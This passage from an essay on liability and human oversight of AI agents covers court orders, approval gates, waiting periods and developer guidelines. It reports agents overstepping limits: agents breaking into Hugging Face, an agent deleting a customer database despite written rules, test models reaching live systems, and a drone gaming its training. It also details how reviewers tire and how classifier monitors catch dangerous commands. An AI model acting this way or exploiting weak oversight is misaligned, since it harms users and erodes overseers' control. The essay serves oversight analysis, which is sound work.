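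A firm with less than the full million can still have a financial reason to take the precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution pays for itself once the firm has about $375,000 to lose, because 8% of that is $30,000. Under negligence law, $300,000 is enough, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution removes the whole 10% risk of having to pay. This is a point in favour of negligence where firms are poor, but only if courts can tell which precautions a firm should have taken, and the Singapore lawyers doubted that courts could do this for agents.

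Agents make the problem worse because they let a very small firm do a great deal of damage. A two-person startup can build an assistant on someone else's model and give it access to thousands of people's accounts. A larger company can also put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts usually don't make the parent company pay.

A cap has much the same effect on a provider with plenty of money. Cutting the chance of the $39,000 database loss from 10% to 2% reduces the customer's expected loss by $3,120, but with liability capped at $240, it saves the provider only $19.20 in expected compensation. The provider may still want to prevent the loss, since customers leave if its agent keeps deleting their data, but the threat of damages adds hardly any incentive.

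Letting victims claim from any of several companies helps if at least one can afford to pay. It also gives a large model developer a reason to check which startups it supplies. The EU directive allows but does not require governments to set up schemes, preferably funded without public money, to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent. The alternative is to require firms to have insurance or financial guarantees beforehand, to show that they can pay.

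### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI can afford to pay damages, so the main question was whether any law would require it to.

The EU directive would not help Hugging Face recover its own losses, because it compensates only individuals. It also applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, which may exclude an agent that a developer is still testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a wider debate about who is responsible for harm during testing. The agent in the Medicare breach was also internal. A developer that runs its own agent is easier for victims to hold responsible than the companies in Alice's case, because it trained the model, built the system and set the task, and so has nobody else in the chain to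 blame.

Hugging Face could try to prove negligence, or rely on laws against unauthorised access to computers. Those laws often require intent, which raises the question, as in the Quoine case, of whose state of mind counts when software acts. More than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios. They could use consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws, but the penalties would not necessarily go to the victim.

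The incident also revived a European debate over AI liability law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims against AI companies, including claims by other businesses. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to also cover testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

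Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act sets duties for AI companies and lets regulators fine them, and the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by agents. But the Act doesn't give victims a right to damages, so it can't replace a liability law for a company in Hugging Face's position.

### Complaint routes for third parties

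Many people harmed by an agent will never make these arguments, because they don't know whom to complain to. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list may have seen only that the place was gone. Shi and DiFranzo looked in their 63 public documents for ways to challenge an agent's action. Only one described a way for users or affected people to do so, although 37 clearly described records of what agents did.

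Someone in the gym customer's position does not need the agent's full log, which could expose other people's data. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible, and how to get the action corrected. Giving each action an ID number would let the organisation find the matching record.

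Under the EU directive, a victim who can't identify a manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU can ask the distributor that supplied the product to name one. A distributor that doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month becomes liable itself. Some online marketplaces face the same rule. A similar duty on businesses that accept bookings or orders from agents would help people who never bought the agent, since the business can often see which account made the change.

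For small losses, even a clear claim against a known company may cost more to pursue than it is worth. The Singapore lawyers suggested quick, simplified forums for consumer disputes about AI, along with duties to keep records and presumptions that make up for missing evidence. Such a forum could order the gym to put the customer back on the waiting list if it ruled before the class.

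## Court orders that stop an agent before the harm

If a court acts before an agent causes harm, nobody has to prove a loss or collect money for it. An injunction might forbid a company from giving its agent access to a client's records. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies. But English and American judges normally award money, and anyone who wants an injunction instead usually has to show that money would not be an adequate remedy.

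### The irreparable injury rule

This condition goes back to a time when England had two sets of courts. The law courts mostly awarded money, and the Court of Chancery could order people to do things, but only if the law courts' remedy was inadequate. The two systems have since merged, and American judges now call the condition the irreparable injury rule.

The US Supreme Court restated the test for a permanent injunction in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on a method of selling goods online, and the patent appeals court followed a general rule that the winner of a patent case gets an injunction. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. To get a permanent injunction, a party that has won at trial must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money can't adequately compensate for the injury, that the hardship on each side justifies an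 order, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, the law professor Douglas Laycock (1990) argued that the rule almost never affects the outcome of a case. He read more than 1,400 cases and found that judges recited the rule constantly but rarely refused an order because of it. In practice, they treated damages as adequate only if the victim could use the money to replace exactly what was lost, which is seldom possible except for goods sold in shops. When judges did refuse an order, another reason usually explained the refusal better, such as the burden on the defendant or a threat to free speech.

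The Supreme Court has since continued to apply the rule, which has changed the outcome of some cases. Lichtman (2007) notes in *Irreparable Benefits* that courts used to presume that patent infringement was irreparable. After *eBay* (2006), they became more willing to refuse an order if the owner had already licensed the patent to others, because the licence fee gave a rough measure of the loss. At least for patents, Laycock's count therefore describes the law before 2006 better than the law since.

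Most victims of an irreversible agent action would satisfy the rule on either view, because money can't replace a lost archive or make a leaked medical file private again. The rule is a bigger obstacle for people who stand to lose only money.

### Orders before a trial

A trial can take years, so anyone trying to prevent imminent harm needs a preliminary injunction, which can last until judgment. Laycock accepted that the irreparable injury rule has real force at this stage, because the court has not yet found that the defendant did anything wrong.

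In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that such harm must be likely. The applicant must also be likely to win at trial, and the balance of hardship and the public interest must favour an order. The Court ruled for the Navy because its need to train outweighed the risk to the whales, even if irreparable harm was likely. In 2024, the Court required the same test in a case about an order to reinstate dismissed Starbucks workers.

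English lawyers call an order against a threatened wrong a *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction. In a 2018 case about a development site in Leeds whose owner feared trespassers, the judge set out a two-part test. The court first asks whether there is a strong probability that the defendant will violate the claimant's rights unless the court stops them. It then asks whether the harm would be so grave and irreparable that damages would be inadequate even if the court issued an immediate order once the violation began.

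The second question assumes that the claimant can return to court while there is still something to save. A fast agent may leave nothing by then, so this part of the test should be easier to meet than in trespass cases. The first part is harder to meet, because an agent's mistake is usually improbable in any one case.

### The formula in American Hospital Supply

In June 1985 Hospital Products, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers, told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. American Hospital Supply, a huge company, believed its contract had just renewed for another year, and it held unsold staplers worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. A trial judge ordered the manufacturer to honour the contract until the trial. Two months later the manufacturer, which had been in financial trouble all along, filed for bankruptcy.

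Judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld the order. A judge who has to decide in a hurry on incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong, he reasoned, and should choose the course with the lower expected cost of error. The judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to outsiders counts toward Hp if it would result from refusing the order, and toward Hd if it would result from granting it.

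Suppose an online shop seeks a court order to keep out a shopping agent and has a 40% chance of winning at trial. Wrongly refusing the order would cost the shop $500,000, and wrongly granting it would cost the agent's maker $200,000. Neither could ever recover the money. The expected cost of refusing is 40% of $500,000, or $200,000, and the expected cost of granting is 60% of $200,000, or $120,000. The judge should therefore grant the order even though the shop will probably lose the case. With these amounts, any chance of winning above about 29% would justify the order. Since Winter, many courts would refuse it because the shop is not likely to win.

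#### Insolvency and the bond

Posner thought the distributor's ordinary commercial loss was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent. People with ordinary claims against a bankrupt company usually recover only a fraction of what it owes them, so a loss can be irreparable even when its exact amount is known. The difficulty of measuring the loss mattered less, because a court's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

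Many small firms that run agents could not pay for the worst harm their agents might cause. A liability cap can also leave the victim without full compensation, even if the defendant is rich. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal held that a clause limiting damages can be a reason to grant an injunction, because a party that agrees to limited compensation has not agreed that the other side may break the contract.

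An order based on the defendant's insolvency may favour one victim over others. The distributor got its contract performed while the manufacturer's other creditors waited, a problem that Posner left to the bankruptcy court. The dissenting judge, Luther Swygert, also thought the argument might be circular, because the court may have helped cause the insolvency that justified its order. The trial judge had issued a first, temporary order on 19 June, and within a week the manufacturer had dismissed its staff and gone into receivership.

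US federal rules generally require a plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which pays the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The distributor's $5 million bond reduced the manufacturer's irreparable harm, because the manufacturer could recover any loss it could prove, but only up to that amount. A wrongly restrained defendant with no bond to claim on usually gets nothing. English courts instead make the claimant promise to pay whatever compensation the court later decides is due.

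In the shopping example, a $150,000 bond would cut the maker's irreparable loss to $50,000 if it could prove its losses. But money from a bond may come too late to save a small company. Posner replied that the manufacturer should have asked for a larger bond. Swygert answered that the company wanted to make surgical supplies rather than live on damages.

#### Objections to the formula

Swygert pointed out that the majority never assigned a number to any variable in its formula. He asked why the court should bother with the formula if it only restated the traditional test. The procedure scholar Linda Mullenix also objected in a 1987 article, likening the formula to the "felicific calculus" with which the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had hoped to add up pleasures and pains. She thought algebra was unsuited to a decision that rests on a judge's discretion.

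Critics of Posner's formula are right that a judge can seldom calculate the answer, and Posner himself offered it as an aid to thinking. The formula still shows how a weaker case can justify an order when the threatened harm is large enough, which is hard to see from a list of four conditions. Companies that set permissions for their own agents can apply the same comparison more literally, because they can measure how often the agents make mistakes.

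Lichtman thinks the formula leaves out half of the problem. A wrong decision can also give somebody an undeserved benefit that no court will take back. He adds the benefit that the defendant gets from a wrongful refusal (Bd) and the benefit that the plaintiff gets from a wrongful order (Bp):

P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

Suppose the agent's maker would keep $100,000 if the court wrongly refused to stop the agent, and the shop would keep $300,000 if the court wrongly stopped it, from customers the agent would have led to cheaper sellers.

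| | Refuse the order | Grant the order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is a mistake | 40% | 60% |
| Irreparable harm | $500,000 to the shop | $200,000 to the maker |
| Expected harm | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Irreparable benefit | $100,000 to the maker | $300,000 to the shop |
| Expected harm and benefit | $240,000 | $300,000 |

Wrongly granting the order would now cost more than wrongly refusing it, so the judge should refuse. A bond can reverse this result again. If the shop has to pay the maker $150,000, the payment reduces both the maker's loss and the shop's gain, and the bottom right figure falls to $120,000.

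Lichtman's version counts money twice when it moves from one side to the other. He defends this by arguing that the gain and the loss have separate effects. If a court wrongly lets a company use a rival's patent until trial, the rival has less reason to invent, and the company has less reason to look for its own method. That seems right, but his version gives judges two more quantities to guess. He accepts that they are bad at such guesses and would have them concentrate on who is likely to win.

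Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, recommends nearly the opposite. He argues that a preliminary injunction is mainly meant to stop one side from doing something irreversible before the court can decide, such as demolishing a disputed house or exporting a disputed Vermeer. Judges should therefore focus mostly on the irreparable harm each side could suffer and less on the merits, and adjust the order as they learn more. This approach suits cases involving agents better, because a judge can quickly understand that a deletion will be permanent, while the legal questions about agents are new and judges are likely to get some of them wrong.

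### Acting in time

American Hospital Supply asked for its first order, a temporary restraining order, on 18 June 1985 and got it the next day. A judge can grant this kind of order on less evidence than a preliminary injunction requires, and sometimes without hearing the other side. Few court orders come much faster, but an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

A court order is most useful against conduct that somebody has announced or keeps repeating. If a company says that its agent will delete old customer accounts on 1 March, a customer who objects can go to court in February.

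A single past accident is usually not enough to get an injunction. In 1983 the US Supreme Court refused one to a man whom Los Angeles police had choked during a traffic stop, because he could not show that they were likely to do it to him again. He could still sue for damages. A customer whose coding agent destroys a database once in every 10,000 tasks would face a similar problem. If the customer expects to run 500 tasks before the trial, the chance of a loss is only about 5%. But among 1,000 such customers, the agent would destroy about 50 databases, so a regulator or attorney general who can act for all of them has a much better case than any one customer.

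Courts can also intervene after an agent has acted but before the effects are final. In 2009 an American bank emailed details of 1,325 customer accounts to the wrong Gmail address. More than a month later a federal court ordered Google to deactivate the account, and the message turned out to be unopened. In 2019 the English High Court froze bitcoin from a ransom payment that investigators had traced to an exchange. These orders worked because an identifiable company still controlled the data or the money. The victim of a deletion could ask a court to order a hosting company to keep the last copy of the data, and a delay like Railway's 48 hours might leave just enough time for that.

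### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up, concerns conduct that was repeated and announced. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Amazon then approached Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent a formal demand on 31 October that the company stop, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*. Perplexity carried on, and did not have the agent identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it.

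Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy all the Amazon data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney found that the harm to Amazon would be irreparable mainly because, without an injunction, Perplexity would keep using agents to access Amazon's systems.

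The judge also refused to make Amazon post a bond. If the order had taken effect and Perplexity had then won on appeal, it would probably have had no way to recover its losses, and it could not have recovered the destroyed data. The order was meant to prevent irreparable harm but would have caused irreparable harm to Perplexity. The appeals court paused it just before it was due to take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

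The same court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the page, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges therefore thought that the user was accessing Amazon's site and that the agent was only a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping the agent get in.

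Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that Amazon could lose customers' goodwill as a result. The judges found this too abstract, and contrasted it with a case in which customs officers had held up goods already promised to new customers. Amazon's expert also described security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's.

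Smith stressed that the decision is narrow. It does not cover tort claims or Amazon's own terms of use, and the result could differ if a company had more control over its agent. If an agent runs on the provider's servers and contacts websites from there, its access might well count as the provider's own. The hacking law is unlikely to help a website owner against an agent like Comet's, so the owner may have to rely on the terms its customers have agreed to.

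Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so the agent could keep shopping on Amazon.

Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta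 says that Muse can't see passwords.

Ten months of litigation had not kept Perplexity's agent out of Amazon's store, but Amazon could block Muse without a court order. A website can block only agents it recognises, so a court order requiring agents to identify themselves might help Amazon more than a ban would.

### Ordering a machine to behave

A judge who is willing to restrain an agent still has to decide what the order should say, which Lemley and Casey think is much harder for machines than for people. They describe engineers who were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever the drone left the circle, the engineers switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone's algorithm learned that, once it was far enough from the centre, the best way back was to leave the circle. An order to train the drone to stay inside would have achieved nothing, because the engineers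 were already trying to do that.

In 2019 Lemley and Casey also worried about translating a judge's words into computer code. This is now easier because language models accept instructions in plain English, so an operator could paste the order into the agent's prompt. But the agent might not follow the order, just as the PocketOS agent deleted the database despite having written safety rules.

The threat of contempt influences the people who run the agent, so the order should tell them what to do. US federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and courts are reluctant to find contempt if there is fair doubt about whether the order covered what happened. An order to "ensure that the agent acts responsibly" is too vague to enforce, whereas a person can follow an order to "revoke every credential that lets the agent delete customer data" and an outsider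 can check that they did.

#### Withdrawal and retraining

The simplest order is to stop using the system. In a 2023 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Lemley and Casey call the most extreme version, taking a machine out of service permanently, the "robot death penalty." Withdrawal is easy to verify, but it takes the system away from everyone who was using it without trouble. An order to remove one of the system's permissions, or to stop serving one kind of customer, will often be enough.

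Retraining keeps the system available, but someone has to define success. After a 2022 settlement, for example, Meta and the US Justice Department did this by setting numerical targets. The department had alleged that Meta's advertising system discriminated in who saw housing adverts, and Meta agreed to build a new one. For about 92% of the housing adverts covered, the balance of men and women who saw the advert had to come within 10% of the balance in the eligible audience.

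A statistical target is much less suitable for irreversible actions than for adverts, where a few badly distributed ones do limited damage. An agent that avoids wrongful deletions in 99.9% of its tasks would still cause about ten in every 10,000 tasks. Retraining can make such an agent safer, but a court that wants to rule out wrongful deletions has to order the operator to remove the agent's permission to delete.

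#### Deleting a model and appointing a monitor

US regulators have made several companies delete models built with data they should not have had. One was Everalbum. Another was WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which agreed in 2022 to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without proper consent. The purpose was to remove what Lichtman would call an irreparable benefit, since a company that deletes only the data still has the model trained on it.

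This reason seldom applies when an agent deletes a database or sends a message, because the company did not gain its model through that mistake. Deleting a model that millions of people use would also be out of proportion to most accidents. If the developer has published the model, it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded, even under a court order.

A court can also appoint an outsider to check compliance. An independent reviewer verified Meta's results under the housing settlement. Most of these measures come from settlements that companies agreed to, so they are weak evidence of what a judge could impose on a company that resisted. A judge did impose a monitor on Apple for two years, after it lost a case in 2013 over fixing e-book prices. Apple fought over the monitor's fees and access to its executives, but an appeals court let the monitor continue.

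A monitor supervising an agent would need access to its permissions and logs, and the technical skill to understand them. A monitor who only reads the logs will learn of a deletion after it has happened. The court could instead require the operator to get the monitor's approval before giving the agent any new power to delete data or send money.

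## Approval gates and waiting periods

A company doesn't need a court order to build an approval gate into its agent's software. The agent must stop at the gate until a person or a rule allows the action. The company can also impose a waiting period, after which the action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Both slow the agent down, and a company that puts a gate in front of every tool call loses most of the benefit of using an agent. Posner's formula for preliminary injunctions can help the company choose which actions to pause.

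### A permission rule

A judge who uses the formula compares the expected cost of wrongly refusing an order with the expected cost of wrongly granting one. A company can make the corresponding mistakes with its agent, by letting a wrong action through or by holding up a right one. It should stop the agent if

p × H > (1 − p) × D

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, H is the unrecoverable harm from carrying out a wrong action, and D is the unrecoverable loss from delaying a right one.

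Suppose an agent is about to delete old records from a live database. It has a 2% chance of having picked the wrong records, causing a $100,000 loss that no backup or refund could recover. Waiting for an employee to check would cost $200 in delayed work. The expected harm of letting the agent proceed is 2% of $100,000, or $2,000, and the expected cost of stopping it unnecessarily is 98% of $200, or $196, so the company should stop it. With these amounts, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 0.2%.

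This applies Posner's formula and is not settled law, but negligence law could lead courts to something similar. Posner described his formula as a counterpart to one that Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under Hand's test, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm the precaution would prevent. A company that skipped a $196 check and destroyed $100,000 worth of a customer's data would have trouble defending itself under that test.

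Only unrecoverable harm counts, so if a tested backup would restore all but $5,000 of the loss, the expected harm falls to $100 and the agent can go ahead. A company might also arrive at $100 because the loss would fall on its customers and a liability cap would limit what it owes them to $5,000. Posner counted harm to outsiders, so the company should use the full $100,000, but it has little financial reason to.

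A company can estimate p from its agent's record, but measuring rare errors takes a long record. If an agent has made 150 deletions without a mistake, its error rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. The company would need about 1,500 flawless deletions to be fairly sure that the rate is below 0.2%. Even then, a new version of the model may behave differently.

So far the example assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only 5% of them, the gate prevents $100 of the $2,000 in losses but still costs $196. The reviewer has to catch at least 9.8% of the mistakes for the gate to break even.

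### How readily people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if an agent is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of its actions. Users look harder at some requests. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

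Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

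The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. But the planted commands were easier to recognise than many real mistakes, such as a normal-looking request to delete the wrong volume. The results cover only coding, and Anthropic published them to promote an automated alternative to manual approval.

Applied to the $100,000 deletion, these catch rates give the following results:

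| Reviewer | Errors caught | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | $2,000 | $196 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $340 | $196 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $272 | $196 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $100 | $196 |

Every prompt about a harmless action makes the reviewer less likely to catch a dangerous one later, so the same gate can be worth having at the start of a session but not at the end. The permission rule leaves out this effect because it treats each action separately.

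Some users get tired of the prompts and switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or turned off prompts for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends each tool call to a classifier designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

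Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

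Although the testers caught few dangerous commands, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Someone who reviews three serious changes a week is probably more alert than someone who has already seen fifty prompts that day.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Approval fatigue would be a smaller problem if agents asked only about irreversible actions, which seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that they make up 0.8% of agents' actions. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. Claude classified each call from its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73%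 appeared to have a human involved in some way.

The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but some calls it classified as having a human involved had none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic does not report how many of the irreversible actions had a human involved.

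The 0.8% figure could be too high or too low. Claude could not see whether a customer had a backup, which determined whether the PocketOS deletion was reversible. It also could not reliably tell real actions from tests, or know whether a person would check an email before the customer's system sent it. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data themselves, for privacy reasons.

Individual agents also differ widely from the average. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task. If it makes 199 edits and then sends one email, 0.5% of its actions are irreversible. For an agent that only answers customers' emails, the share could be close to 100%. Waghmare and Sufi's registry rated 21% of tools irreversible, but that figure and the average could both be right if agents mostly use the other tools.

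Rare actions are also hard to pick out. About eight in 1,000 tool calls would be irreversible. If the software that decides when to ask the user flagged all eight, but also flagged 5% of the other 992 by mistake, the user would see about 50 unnecessary prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, 50 prompts were enough to lower the catch rate to about 5%.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The company found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work, and that oversight rules should focus on whether people can intervene effectively.

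Relying on users to interrupt an agent makes sense when they can correct a mistake after noticing it. It makes much less sense for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, which nobody can interrupt afterward. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a message records the user's consent too late. They would put checkpoints before actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect other people. Only six of the 63 public documents they examined clearly described where an agent's checkpoints were.

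### Waiting periods and option value

With a waiting period, no one has to make the right decision the moment a prompt appears. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why waiting can be valuable even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the owner of a natural area is deciding whether to develop it. An owner who waits and learns that the land is worth more untouched can leave it alone, which is no longer possible after building on it. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping the choice open.

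Suppose an agent could delete an old archive and save $1,000 in storage. The archive has a 1% chance of containing data worth $40,000. The company can keep it for two more weeks for $50 and find out whether it does.

| | Archive is worthless (99%) | Archive is valuable (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $1,000 | −$39,000 | $600 |
| Wait, then decide | $950 | −$50 | $940 |

Deleting the archive now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth $340 more because the company avoids the one deletion in a hundred that would be a disaster. A company that looked only at the average profit from deleting now would approve the deletion.

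The company gains from waiting only if it learns something during those two weeks. If nobody looks at the archive, the company pays $50 and deletes the data anyway, which lowers the expected value to $550. Waiting is worth the $50 if there is at least a 13% chance that somebody will recognise a valuable archive in time.

System administrators sometimes cut off access to a database before deleting it and wait to see who complains. Railway's 48-hour delay works similarly, since a company usually notices quickly when its live database disappears. The delay would be too short for records that an accountant opens once a year. A delay also has to cover every way of deleting data, which Railway's did not until after the PocketOS incident.

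A waiting period is less useful for messages than for deletions. A missing database causes visible problems while the company can still restore it, but a mistaken email causes none until someone receives it. Holding the email for an hour helps only if a person reads it in that time, so the company might as well use an approval gate. The same is true of payments unless the company uses the delay to check them, for example by calling a supplier whose bank details have just changed.

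### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for organisations that use agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The May version of this non-binding guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletions, outgoing communications and payments. It also recommends approval for other high-stakes actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases the agent makes without asking.

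IMDA treats reversibility as one of several factors that determine how much harm an agent could do. An agent can usually move a meeting it scheduled on the wrong day, but entering into a contract creates obligations that are harder to undo.

Much of the guidance aims to keep reviewers from approving requests automatically. A request should be short and make the risk clear, without pages of logs. Reviewers should be able to edit the plan for a complicated task, and the organisation can require a written reason for their decision on a high-risk action. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond.

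A low rejection rate can mean either that reviewers aren't paying attention or that the agent makes few mistakes. An organisation could tell the difference by occasionally planting a harmless test prompt, as Anthropic's experiment did. Airport X-ray machines similarly show screeners false images of weapons to check that they are still looking.

One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos sorts the requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether it could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including those for password resets and access, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and people handle the remaining 10%. A reviewer checks a sample of the automated work every two weeks.

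Dayos considers everything in the automated group fully reversible, which seems too optimistic. If the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, the company can withdraw the access two weeks later, but it can't undo the disclosure if that person has already read the files.

Another case study shows how reducing approval prompts can weaken review. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs approval before it edits files or runs shell commands. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval for shell commands is permanent for that project or command. If a developer approves a command for test data in March, the agent may therefore run it on live data in June without new approval, unless Tencent's monitoring flags it as suspicious. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps developers who would not otherwise understand them.

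### Developers' guidelines for their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says they should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, ideally without any work from the user. Before an irreversible step, a model should try to limit what could go wrong, for example by backing up the data, doing a dry run, or writing down how to reverse the step.

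In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model should offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them, and show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. Archiving is often better than an approval gate, because the user doesn't have to spot any important emails among hundreds before the agent acts.

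OpenAI also wants the user and the model to agree on the scope of a task in advance, including what the model may spend, when it must ask and when its authority ends. For a business trip to London, for example, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, then books the trip within those limits. OpenAI warns that asking for too many trivial confirmations could teach users to accept all of them. Claude Code users almost always approve individual prompts but often reject plans, and a single agreement about the whole trip is more like a plan.

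Under another OpenAI rule, a model should treat its actions as having real effects, even if it suspects it is in a test, unless its instructions explicitly say otherwise. The exception could be a problem. The Claude models that reached live systems during Anthropic's tests had wrongly assumed from their instructions that they were offline, and a model that followed OpenAI's rule might have made the same mistake.

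Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* calls for humans to keep control over how agents pursue their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says the model should take special care with destructive actions, and that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. It also says that on long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer.

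Users can also set permissions in the software. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of someone who always lets Claude read their calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. This is more useful than a single permission for the whole calendar because it requires approval only for the irreversible action.

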